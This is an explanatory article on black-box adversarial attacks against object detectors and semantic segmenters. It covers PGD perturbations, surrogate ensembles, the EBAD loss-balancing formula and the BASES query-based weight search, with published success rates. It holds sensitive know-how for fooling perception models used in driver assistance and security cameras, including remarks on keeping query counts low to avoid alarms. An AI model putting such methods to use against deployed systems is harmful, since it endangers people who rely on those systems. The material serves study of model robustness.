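# Attacking unseen object detectors and segmenters with several surrogate models and a few queries

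## Detectors, segmenters and black-box attacks on them

An object detector finds the objects in an image and puts a labelled box around each one. A semantic segmenter gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and inspection machines use models of both kinds. Like image classifiers, these models can produce wrong outputs when someone makes small, calculated changes to the pixels, even though the picture looks the same to a person.

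An attacker who has the model's weights can compute that pattern directly, which researchers call a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights and has to use substitute models, the hidden model's outputs, or both. The hidden model is called the victim, and a substitute that the attacker has full access to is called a surrogate. Several surrogates attacked together with one pattern form an ensemble.

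### What the models output

For each object, a detector returns a class label, four numbers that give the position and size of a box, and a confidence score. The output for K objects is K rows of six entries, and K varies from image to image. A semantic segmenter returns a grid as large as the image, with one class per pixel. It does not separate neighbouring objects of the same class, so two cars parked side by side become one "car" region. Instance segmenters such as Mask R-CNN return a box, a label and a pixel mask for each object.

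Most of these models have two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent edges, textures and larger shapes. Developers usually pretrain it on image classification. The head turns the features into boxes and labels, or into a class for each pixel. Developers combine the parts freely, so two detectors with different names may share a backbone design. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, convolutional networks of 50 and 101 layers, are common backbones. Swin-T is a newer backbone that uses the transformer architecture.

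Detectors differ mainly in how the head produces its boxes. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by the number of stages and by the use of anchors, which are preset boxes of various shapes that the network shifts and resizes to fit the objects. In Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, a region proposal network marks places likely to contain an object, then a second network classifies each place and refines the box. One-stage detectors such as YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast. Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS and FoveaBox predict boxes directly. DETR, the detection transformer, passes the backbone's features through a transformer that outputs a set of boxes. Its training pairs each true object with one prediction, so DETR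 needs neither anchors nor the step in which most other detectors delete duplicate boxes.

The segmenters that recur in the attack literature are more similar to one another. FCN, the fully convolutional network, is the early design that adapted a classifier to label each pixel. PSPNet adds pooling at several scales, so a pixel's label can depend on the wider scene, and DeepLabV3 uses convolutions that skip over pixels to cover a wider area.

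Detectors with different architectures are trained to minimize different losses. For example, Faster R-CNN has loss terms for its region proposal network, and YOLO has no such terms. Classifiers, in contrast, almost all train with the same cross-entropy loss. This difference matters to an attacker because the usual attack perturbs the image to change the training loss.

### The perturbation and how an attacker computes it

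An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image $x$, giving the attacked image $x^* = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With a budget of 10, a red value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) uses budgets of 10, 20 or 30 against detectors and 8 against segmenters. Success rates rise quickly with the budget, so a comparison between two attacks means little unless their budgets match.

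The workhorse for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small or zero perturbation and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(\delta^t - \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta^t),\,y^*)\right)\right)$$

Here $\delta^t$ is the perturbation after $t$ steps, $f$ is the model that the attacker holds, $y^*$ is the output that the attacker wants, and $L$ is the model's training loss, which measures how far the current output is from $y^*$. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same step size $\lambda$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If the attacker wants any wrong output, the original output $y$ replaces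 $y^*$ and the minus sign becomes a plus, so that the loss increases. An attack typically takes a few dozen steps, and each one needs the gradient. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so a black-box attacker runs PGD on surrogates.

### Goals and scores

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A vanishing attack makes a detector miss an object. Papers differ slightly in how they classify vanishing attacks. Nguyen and colleagues treat them as targeted, with "background" as the target, while Cai and colleagues place them alongside untargeted attacks as an easier problem than relabelling.

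For targeted attacks on detectors, Cai and colleagues pick one object the victim detects in the clean image and choose a target class that does not appear in the image, such as "car" for a person. The attack succeeds if the victim predicts the target class in a box that overlaps the object's region with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.3. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The threshold is lenient because a box of the right size, shifted sideways by half its width, has an IoU of one third and passes. As stated, the rule also does not require the original label to disappear. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that pass.

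Researchers often evaluate untargeted and vanishing attacks by the victim's mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. A lower mAP means a stronger attack. An mAP can't be converted into a success rate, or the reverse, because mAP is calculated over a whole set of images while a success rate counts the individual images on which the attack succeeds.

Attacks on segmenters have their own two scores. Untargeted attacks use mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true pixels for each class and averages it over the classes. The models that Cai and colleagues attacked scored between 77% and 79% on clean street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and a good attack lowers the score towards zero. For targeted attacks, they took the class that fills the largest area, often road or building, and tried to turn the whole region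 into the class that the model considered least likely there. The score for these attacks is the pixel success ratio, the share of pixels in the region that receive the attacker's label.

### Transfer attacks and query attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on surrogate models on their own machine, then sends the perturbed image to the victim. The attack needs only one query because it doesn't use the victim's outputs. However, it often fails, and targeted attacks fail more often than untargeted ones.

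In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly alters an image, submits it to the victim model, reads the output and keeps the alterations that help. Each submission is one query. Given enough queries, this is the more reliable method because it optimises against the actual victim, but it typically takes hundreds or thousands of them. Two attacks built for detectors, PRFA and GARSDC, used 3,500 and 1,837 queries in the comparison by Cai and colleagues. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) adds that so many queries are costly and easily raise alarms.

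Attacks are also less reliable when the change allowed to the image is small. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (*Out-of-the-box*, 2025) ran Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, against a YOLO detector for up to 3,500 iterations with a strict limit on the total change to the image. The attack removed the detection in 27.7% of cases and changed the label in only 5.4%.

How a black-box attack proceeds depends largely on what the victim model returns. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on classifiers, separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidences, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. If the confidence for "person" falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker knows that the last change helped. With labels alone, the attacker sees no effect until the label flips. Decision-based attacks on classifiers can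 need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), and a defender can look for that similarity. Even without confidences, a detector returns boxes as well as labels, so it gives an attacker somewhat more information than a label-only classifier does.

Cai and colleagues combined the two routes in 2023. They compute the perturbation on an ensemble of surrogates, weighting each surrogate's loss. Weight balancing sets the initial weights without queries so that all surrogates start with equal influence. Weight search then adjusts the weights based on the victim's outputs, within 5 to 20 queries. It selects the weights that give the lowest victim loss, which the attacker can compute only if the victim returns confidences. The query count includes the attacked images sent to the victim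 but excludes the clean image, which Cai and colleagues also ran through the victim to choose the object to attack.

### Why one surrogate often fails

PGD can lower the loss of the model it runs on by exploiting quirks that no other model shares. When Cai and colleagues used Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, with a budget of 10, their targeted attack succeeded on 74.7% of images against Faster R-CNN itself, 30% to 40% against four other convolutional detectors, and 10.6% against DETR.

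The backbone accounts for a good part of the difference in how well attacks transfer. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted PGD with a budget of 16 on each of eleven detectors and instance segmenters and tested each model's perturbations on all the others. The perturbation for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut that model's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. It transferred well to two models with the same type of backbone but different heads, cutting a RetinaNet from 28.7 to 2.2 and a Mask R-CNN, which does instance segmentation, from 19.8 to 1.5. It transferred much less well to a Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone, whose mAP fell only from 31.8 to 17.0.

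Besides the backbone, the rest of the architecture affects transfer, and the training data seems to as well. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and measured transfer as the loss of accuracy on the second model divided by the loss on the first. PGD perturbations transferred fully to three other DETR variants, with ratios of 106% to 109%. For a Faster R-CNN that also has a ResNet-50 backbone, the ratio was 54.8% on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and 77.6% on the driving dataset KITTI, for which the researchers had retrained the models.

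Transfer between two detectors also depends on which one is the surrogate. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested adversarial patches, visible printed patterns that do not have to stay within a pixel budget. Patches made on Deformable DETR, a DETR variant, worked against YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO models worked against Deformable DETR between 16% and 62% of the time. An attacker with only one surrogate therefore cannot tell beforehand whether it is a good choice.

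Attacking several surrogates at once is meant to make a perturbation more likely to fool an unseen model. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) picture each model as having its own region of perturbations that fool it, with more overlap between the regions of similar models. In this picture, a perturbation that fools five different models lies where their regions overlap, and is more likely to lie in a sixth model's region too. The paper is about choosing surrogates for safety tests. It supports this intuition but contains no experiments.

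Using more surrogates helps attacks transfer between classifiers, but targeted attacks still rarely transfer to a different kind of model. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, an untargeted attack computed on one convolutional network fooled four transformer classifiers 23% of the time on average. The same basic attack computed on four convolutional networks together fooled them 54% of the time. A targeted attack with a plain ensemble succeeded on those transformers in less than 1% of cases. Ensembles of detectors have a further problem, because detector losses have very different scales and a simple sum lets one model dominate.

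Whether such an attack is a real threat to detectors and segmenters depends on three things: how much an ensemble gains over a single surrogate at the same pixel budget, before and after the weight search; how many queries that gain takes; and whether it holds on victims outside the ensemble. The results of Chen and colleagues complicate the last question, because an ensemble can leave out RetinaNet but still include its ResNet-50 backbone as part of Faster R-CNN.

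## Balancing the losses of several detectors

An ensemble attack uses the same PGD update as an attack on one model, but the loss is a weighted sum over several models. Suppose the attacker holds $N$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and gives surrogate $i$ the weight $\alpha_i$. The attacked image is then

$$x^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, L_i(f_i(x'), y^*)$$

where $x'$ can be any image within the pixel budget, $L_i$ is the training loss of surrogate $i$ and $y^*$ is the desired output, as before. At every step the attacker adds up the surrogates' weighted gradients and takes the sign of the total, so doubling all the weights changes nothing. What matters is the ratio between them.

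Most of the evidence on how to choose this ratio for detectors comes from one research group at the University of California, Riverside, which developed three related attacks. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed ratio. BASES, from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022), starts from equal weights. EBAD (Cai and colleagues, 2023), which attacks detectors and segmenters, computes a starting ratio for each image.

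### Why detectors need the loss version

With classifiers, an attacker can combine models at three points. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Write $z_i$ for the logits of model $i$ and $p_i(y^*)$ for the probability it gives the target class. The attacker can then minimize any of these:

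$$-\log \sum_i \alpha_i\, p_i(y^*) \qquad L\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i z_i,\; y^*\Big) \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i\, L(z_i, y^*)$$

An attack can combine its surrogates by averaging their probabilities, their logits or their losses. Wang and colleagues credit the first method to a group led by Yanpei Liu and the other two to a group led by Yinpeng Dong. Dong's group reported that averaging logits works best, but Cai and colleagues did not find this when they tested BASES. In their small comparison, a targeted attack on the classifier VGG-19 with 20 surrogates and 100 images, averaging losses did as well as the other two methods or better.

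The first two versions only work if each output means the same thing in every model. For example, entry 207 of the logit vector has to stand for the same class in all of them. Classifiers trained on the same dataset meet this condition, but detectors don't. One detector may return four boxes for an image and another seven, and the third box of the first has no particular connection to the third box of the second. However, every detector has a training loss, a single number that the attacker can differentiate with respect to the pixels, so the attacker can add up the losses of any set of detectors, whatever their architecture.

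### Why a plain sum attacks mostly one detector

Adding losses makes sense only if they are similar in size. Classifiers usually meet this condition because they share the cross-entropy loss. The segmenters that Cai and colleagues used for EBAD also met it, but the detectors did not. On 500 images from Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 labelled object classes, the loss of YOLOv3 for a targeted attack was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN.

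This ratio is a poor measure of which detector is harder to fool. The size of a training loss depends on choices such as whether the developers sum or average over boxes and how heavily they weight each term. If they multiplied the whole loss by 60 and divided the learning rate by 60, training would produce much the same detector. In the attack, though, that detector's gradient would be 60 times larger.

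If YOLOv3's gradient at a pixel is +3 and Faster R-CNN's is −0.1, the sum is +2.9, so the attack follows YOLOv3 and slightly raises Faster R-CNN's loss. The same thing happens at nearly every pixel where the two gradients have opposite signs, so the update is almost the same as in an attack on YOLOv3 alone. In the EBAD experiments, when the attacker had full access to both models, a budget of 10 and both weights set to 1, the targeted attack succeeded on 91.5% of images against YOLOv3 and on 27.9% against Faster R-CNN.

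The imbalance also occurs without YOLOv3. In the supplement to the EBAD paper, Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR and doubled the budget to 20. The unweighted sum then fooled Deformable DETR 69.5% of the time but Faster R-CNN only 8.5%.

### The balancing formula

EBAD corrects the imbalance by giving each surrogate a weight inversely proportional to its own loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(f_j(x), y^*)}{N\, L_i(f_i(x), y^*)}$$

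Each surrogate's weight is the average of all the surrogates' losses on the clean image, divided by that surrogate's own loss. The attacker computes the weights separately for each image and target, using only the surrogates' losses.

Suppose YOLOv3 has a loss of 60 and Faster R-CNN a loss of 1. The sum is 61 and $N$ is 2, so YOLOv3 gets a weight of 61/120, or about 0.51, and Faster R-CNN gets 61/2, or 30.5. Each weighted loss is 30.5, so the total is still 61 but each detector contributes half of it. At the pixel from the earlier example, YOLOv3 now contributes about +1.5 and Faster R-CNN about −3.05, so the pixel moves the other way.

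The formula makes the losses equal, but the attack follows their gradients, which can still differ greatly. If one detector's loss is larger only because of a constant factor, dividing by the loss removes that factor from the gradient too. But some of a detector's loss may come from terms that the perturbation hardly affects. Those terms increase the loss and so reduce the detector's weight, even though they contribute almost nothing to its gradient.

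It is possible to say exactly what the balanced attack does at its first step. Writing $S$ for the sum of the losses on the clean image, the combined gradient is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \nabla L_i = \frac{S}{N} \sum_i \frac{\nabla L_i}{L_i} = \frac{S}{N}\, \nabla \sum_i \log L_i$$

The first step therefore reduces the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so a 1% reduction counts the same whichever detector it comes from. This holds only at the start, because EBAD does not recompute the weights as PGD proceeds. If YOLOv3's loss falls from 60 to 6 while Faster R-CNN's falls from 1 to 0.5, the weighted losses, which started equal, become about 3 and 15.

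The earlier context-aware attack tried to solve this problem with a fixed ratio. Cai and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN four times the weight of YOLOv3 and wrote that they chose the weights to balance the individual loss terms. With the losses the group later measured for EBAD, this ratio would still leave YOLOv3's weighted loss about 15 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. A fixed ratio also does not adjust when the losses vary from image to image.

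### What balancing gains without any queries

To measure the effect of balancing, Cai and colleagues attacked 500 VOC images containing two to six objects each. The surrogates were Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the victims were five other detectors. All the models came from the open-source library MMDetection and were trained on COCO. The table gives targeted attack success rates in percent at a budget of 10, with no weight search. The last row is from a separate experiment in the same paper, with Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate.

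| Surrogates | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox | FreeAnchor | DETR | Average of the five victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equal weights | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Both, balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 36.0 | 12.2 | 27.9 |
| Faster R-CNN alone | 74.7 | – | 31.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 10.6 | 28.7 |

Balancing nearly tripled the average success rate on the victims, from 9.8% to 27.9%. It lowered the success rate on YOLOv3 by about 6 points and raised it on Faster R-CNN by 43. Balancing also helped at a different budget and on a different dataset. At a budget of 30 on VOC, the victims' average rose from 19.1% to 48.0%. On COCO images at a budget of 10, it rose from 4.6% to 16.0%, according to the supplement by Cai and colleagues. With Deformable DETR in place of YOLOv3, on VOC at a budget of 20, it rose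 from 9.0% to 41.4%.

The context-aware attack's fixed ratio falls in between. Cai and colleagues also ran a baseline that changed only the victim object. With the same two surrogates, dataset and budget, it averaged 16.4% on the same five victims. The two papers' attacks may differ in other details, such as the number of steps, so the gap between 16.4% and 27.9% can't be attributed to the weights alone.

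### The comparison with one surrogate

In the last row of the table, however, Faster R-CNN alone had an average success rate of 28.7% on the five victims, against 27.9% for the balanced pair. It did better on RetinaNet, FoveaBox and FreeAnchor, while the pair did better on Libra R-CNN and DETR. With 500 images, a success rate near 30% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two attacks are effectively tied.

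The single-surrogate detector row comes from an experiment that varied the number of surrogates from one to five, and Cai and colleagues state that this experiment used five queries. With one surrogate, however, a weight search has no effect, because changing the only weight multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged and produces the same perturbation. For segmenters, they state explicitly in the paper and its supplement that the single-surrogate attack used no queries and no weight search. The detector row is therefore almost certainly a plain transfer attack. If they did run it for five rounds, it could have benefited from extra gradient steps or repeated tries, but not from a better choice of weights.

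In the same experiment, the result for two surrogates does include the weight search. Its large improvement over the single surrogate therefore combines the effects of the second model and the queries, though readers could easily credit all of it to the ensemble.

At this budget, adding YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN did not improve transfer before any queries. With equal weights, it cut the average from 28.7% to 9.8%. Balancing the losses raised the pair's average by 18 points, which only returned it to about the level of Faster R-CNN alone, the better of the two surrogates.

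The paper does not report an attack on YOLOv3 alone, but the unbalanced pair is close to one, which suggests that YOLOv3 alone would average somewhere near 10%. If so, the balanced pair still has a practical advantage, because an attacker who cannot know which surrogate is better gets about the same result as one who picked correctly. Faster R-CNN was probably a favourable choice against these victims. Libra R-CNN is a modified Faster R-CNN, and in MMDetection's standard versions, Faster R-CNN and all five victims use ResNet backbones, while YOLOv3 uses Darknet-53.

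A second, less controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. The Zero-Query Attack, an earlier method, uses Faster R-CNN as its only surrogate to estimate which of several attacks is most likely to work, then sends only that one. At a budget of 20, the supplement lists its average as 49.6% on RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox. On the same victims without queries, the balanced pair of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 averaged 45.4%, and the pair with Deformable DETR averaged 41.1%. Cai and colleagues took the Zero-Query figures from that method's own paper, so the conditions may not match exactly.

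This test on detectors gives no support at $N = 2$ to the general claim that ensembles transfer better, a claim based largely on evidence from classifiers. The test doesn't refute the claim, because it covers only one pair of surrogates on one task, and targeted relabelling is the hardest goal for a transfer attack.

### Conflicts that balanced losses leave in place

One possible reason for the tie is that balancing lets both detectors influence the perturbation but doesn't align their gradients. Where the gradients point in opposite directions, the perturbation can improve the attack on only one detector.

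Some researchers have therefore worked on the gradients directly. *RPAttack* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN together with small patches. It takes the sign of each detector's gradient and then adds the signs, so the size of a loss has no effect. EBAD instead adds the weighted gradients and takes the sign of the total. In RPAttack, a pixel moves two steps where the two detectors agree and doesn't move where they disagree. The update also has a weight for each detector, meant to stop the attack from over-optimizing one of them. As printed, the weight is the number of objects detected in the attacked image minus the number detected in the clean one, or 1 if that is larger, so it stays at 1 unless the attack creates extra detections.

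Stabilizing the gradients improved the attack only slightly. Huang and colleagues tested it on VOC images of sheep, where a score of 1 means that every object disappears. Without their method for refining the patch, stabilization raised the score from 0.943 to 0.952 on YOLOv4 and from 0.892 to 0.896 on Faster R-CNN. With that method, both scores were already 1. There was little room for improvement because the attack had full access to both detectors and patches can change pixels far more than a perturbation budget of 10 allows. The experiment doesn't show whether this balancing helps against an unseen model.

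More recent work treats conflict between detectors as the main obstacle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, design camouflage textures for vehicles and report that different detectors' gradients on a texture vary greatly in size and often oppose each other. Two detectors' gradients can point in opposite directions on a car door and in the same direction on its roof. At each step, the method computes each detector's gradient for one small square of texture at a time, then transforms the gradients to have equal length and be at right angles to one another, so that they can't cancel out. It then gives more weight to the detectors that are proving hardest to fool.

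TACO, an earlier camouflage attack, adds up the losses of several YOLO models with equal weights. When Liu and colleagues replaced those models with very different detectors, TACO transferred less well than HTCA, an attack trained on a single model. HTCA also disrupts the detector's internal features, so the two attacks differ in more than the number of surrogates.

Larger ensembles can make the conflict worse. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), a study of attacks with growing numbers of surrogates, found that with common optimizers the averaged gradient eventually shrinks to zero and the attack stalls. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence for driving systems that generates many versions of a detector and uses ten of them at once. A patch trained on ten generated detectors did worse than one trained on two, apparently because it had to hide the object from more models.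 The EBAD results may show a slight version of the same effect, since adding YOLOv3 with balanced weights reduced the attack's success on Faster R-CNN itself from 74.7% to 71.1%, and on FreeAnchor from 40.4% to 36.0%.

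## Searching the ensemble weights with the victim's answers

Weight balancing gives every surrogate the same influence, but the best mix probably depends on the victim. If the victim resembles Faster R-CNN, a perturbation weighted towards Faster R-CNN should transfer better, but the attacker can't know about the resemblance in advance. The attacker can use a few queries instead, sending the victim images crafted with different weights and keeping the weights that work best.

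### Two nested problems

BASES, the version for classifiers, and EBAD, the version for detectors and segmenters, both put one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is the ensemble attack itself. For a fixed set of weights $\alpha$, the attacker runs PGD on the surrogates and gets an attacked image $x^*(\alpha)$, without any queries. The outer problem is to choose the weights:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\; L_v\big(f_v(x^*(\alpha)),\, y^*\big)$$

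Here $f_v$ is the victim and $L_v$ measures how far its output is from the one the attacker wants. For classifiers, Cai and colleagues mainly use a margin loss. If $z_j$ is the victim's score for class $j$, then

$$L_v = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq y^*} z_j - z_{y^*},\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that limits how far the loss can fall. The loss is positive while some other class scores higher than the target class, and it turns negative once the target class leads, so its sign shows whether the attack has worked.

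Without the gradient of $L_v$, the attacker can only try a value of $\alpha$, solve the inner problem, submit the image and read the result.

Cai and colleagues observed that a perturbation made with arbitrary ensemble weights often fools all the surrogates, at least when they are classifiers. But different weights produce different perturbations, and only some of these also fool the victim.

### The search step by step

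The BASES search works as follows:

1. Set every weight to $1/N$, craft an image and submit it to the victim. Stop if the attack succeeds.
2. Pick one surrogate, either in a fixed cycle or at random. Make two copies of the weights. Raise that surrogate's weight by a step $\eta$ in one copy and lower it by $\eta$ in the other, then rescale each copy so that no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.
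3. Craft one image with each copy and submit both. Stop if either succeeds.
4. Otherwise keep the copy with the lower victim loss and go back to step 2 with another surrogate, until the query budget runs out.

This is a form of coordinate descent, which improves one variable at a time. It doesn't estimate a gradient and only requires comparing two tries to see which came closer.

The two versions of the BASES paper differ on step 4. In the first, from August 2022, Cai and colleagues compare both new copies with the current weights, so the weights stay the same if both copies are worse. In the November 2022 revision, they compare only the two new copies with each other, so the weights change in every round, even if that makes the victim's loss worse. The first rule needs no extra queries, because the attacker already has the loss for the current weights.

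EBAD keeps this loop but starts from the balanced weights instead of equal ones. It then cycles through the weights, changing one at a time by a step $\gamma$.

### A small example

Suppose an attacker has two surrogates, A and B, a step of 0.2 and a budget of five queries. The losses in this table are invented for illustration, but the weights follow from the BASES rules.

| Query | Change | Weight of A | Weight of B | Victim loss | Outcome |
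|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 3.0 | Fails |
| 2 | Raise A | 0.583 | 0.417 | 2.1 | Fails, but the attacker keeps these weights |
| 3 | Lower A | 0.375 | 0.625 | 3.8 | Fails |
| 4 | Raise B | 0.486 | 0.514 | 2.9 | Fails |
| 5 | Lower B | 0.729 | 0.271 | −0.3 | Succeeds |

For query 2, the attacker raises A's weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The weights now add up to 1.2, so the attacker divides both by 1.2 to get 0.583 and 0.417. Queries 4 and 5 start from these weights and change B's weight.

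Query 4 nearly repeats query 1, because raising B's weight undoes most of what raising A's did. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so two surrogates give the attacker one quantity to search, and $N$ surrogates give $N-1$ independent ratios. In the example command on the EBAD code page, Cai and colleagues attack a segmenter with two surrogates and 20 queries, so all 20 queries go to searching a single ratio.

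The example also shows why the starting weights matter. After five queries, the weight ratio has moved from 1:1 to only about 2.7:1, while balancing YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN takes nearly 60:1. A search that starts from equal weights can't get close to that in two rounds with steps of this size. With the balanced start, the attacker can use the queries to adapt to the victim instead of correcting the scale of the losses. Cai and colleagues treat a weight search without balancing as equivalent to BASES, and the balanced start did better against all five of their victim detectors.

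Balanced starting weights make it hard to use one step size for every surrogate. In the earlier example with losses of 60 and 1, the balanced weights were about 0.51 for YOLOv3 and 30.5 for Faster R-CNN. A step of 0.1 would change YOLOv3's weight by about 20% and Faster R-CNN's by 0.3%. Lowering YOLOv3's weight by 1 would make it negative, which would push the perturbation away from fooling YOLOv3. The step should therefore be proportional to the weight, or the attacker should rescale the weights first. Cai and colleagues describe $\gamma$ only as a step size, so anyone who reproduces the attack from the paper has to choose a scaling rule.

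### Counting the queries

The search uses one query for the first image and two for each weight it changes. With five queries and five surrogates, it can change at most two of the five weights, so the order in which the attacker goes through the surrogates matters. Changing every weight once takes 11 queries with five surrogates and 41 with 20.

BASES and EBAD count queries slightly differently. In BASES, the first transfer attempt is query one. In EBAD, Cai and colleagues define $Q$ as the number of times they test a generated image on the victim, which would also include the first attempt, but their segmentation tables label the plain transfer attack $Q=0$. A result at $Q=20$ may therefore mean 20 submissions or 21. The difference is negligible at $Q=20$, but at $Q=5$ it determines whether the search ends after two full rounds or halfway through a third.

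The query counts for BASES and EBAD are not directly comparable. The two or three queries reported for BASES are averages over images, and the search stops at the first success. The five queries in the EBAD detector experiments are a maximum, so the average there is lower. Neither number includes the gradient steps on the surrogates, which require no queries to the victim.

### Why the search needs so few queries

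An attacker who ignores surrogates and estimates the victim's gradient directly has to deal with far more variables. The simplest method is to nudge each pixel value up and down in turn, submit both images and take the difference between the losses. An ImageNet classifier takes about 270,000 input values, according to *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019), so one complete estimate takes about 540,000 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. The BASES search has only as many variables as there are surrogates. With 20 surrogates, trying every weight in both directions takes 40 queries.

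Other attacks fall between these extremes. Cheng and colleagues also begin with a surrogate, but use its gradient as a first guess at the victim's. Their method, P-RGF, moves the image slightly in random directions that lean towards the surrogate's gradient, and estimates the victim's gradient from the changes in the victim's loss. They derive how strongly the directions should lean, which depends on the number of queries, the number of input values and the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

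Their formula implies that, with 270,000 input values and 50 queries per estimate, it is best to use the surrogate's gradient alone once its cosine similarity to the victim's gradient reaches about 0.02. At that similarity the two gradients are almost at right angles, but the surrogate's still gives a better direction than 50 random probes.

An ensemble offers several such directions, and an attacker can use queries to learn how to mix them. Before BASES, *Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces* (Yuan, 2021) modelled the victim as a learned linear mixture of surrogates and reported up to 50% fewer queries than the best earlier attacks. BASES searches only for weights that produce an image that fools the victim, without trying to imitate it.

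The small search space is also the method's main limit. The surrogates produce every image the attacker submits, so if no mixture of them fools the victim, more queries won't help. Success therefore depends on which models the attacker has collected, whereas a search over pixels can keep improving as long as the attacker can keep querying.

### Results on ordinary classifiers

BASES worked well on classifiers. Cai and colleagues used 20 of the 56 ImageNet classifiers then in the Torchvision library as surrogates and attacked three others: VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. They tested 1,000 images, each with its own target label. Targeted attacks succeeded on about 96% to 99.7% of images, depending on the victim, with an average of about two to three queries. The best earlier methods needed at least 30 times as many. Untargeted attacks succeeded on over 99% of images with one or two queries.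 BASES also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service.

The low average number of queries implies that much of the success came from the 20 surrogates themselves, and less from the weight search than the method's name suggests. Every attack uses at least one query, for the first transfer attempt. If the successful attacks on a victim took two queries on average, at least two thirds of them finished within three queries, after the attacker had changed at most one of the 20 weights.

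The ensemble also included close relatives of all three victims, namely VGG-13 and VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201, and ResNeXt-101. Having two smaller versions of the victim's architecture helps an attacker, so the figures are closer to a best case than to what the attack would achieve against an unfamiliar architecture.

To check whether a better search would help, Cai and colleagues also compared the one-weight-at-a-time search with one that updated all the weights using the victim's true gradient, which a black-box attacker can't obtain. The two searches reached about the same success rates, so the simpler one loses little. However, most of the attacks finished within a few queries, which left little room for a difference to show.

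Zheng and colleagues benchmarked 29 query attacks on classifiers and placed BASES among the most query-efficient methods, all of which use surrogates. They ranked a later method called MCG first among attacks that use scores, with P-RGF close behind.

### What the victim has to reveal

The search needs a number that measures how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. For a classifier, the attacker can compute the margin loss from either raw scores or probabilities, because the difference between the logarithms of two class probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores.

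When the victim returns only its top label, the attacker cannot compare two failed tries. Cai and colleagues therefore run the search against another model that does return scores, save the perturbations it produces along the way, and submit the perturbed images to the label-only victim one at a time until one works. They report that this fooled a variety of classifiers more than 90% of the time in targeted attacks, with fewer than three queries on average, and almost always in untargeted attacks, with fewer than two.

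The replay is a short series of transfer attacks that does not adapt to the victim. It works because the images differ enough for one to succeed where another fails. Some of the gain from a search with scores must also come from trying several different images, since an attacker with five tries beats an attacker with one even if they choose the weights blindly. Comparing the search with a single transfer attack therefore overstates the benefit of the feedback.

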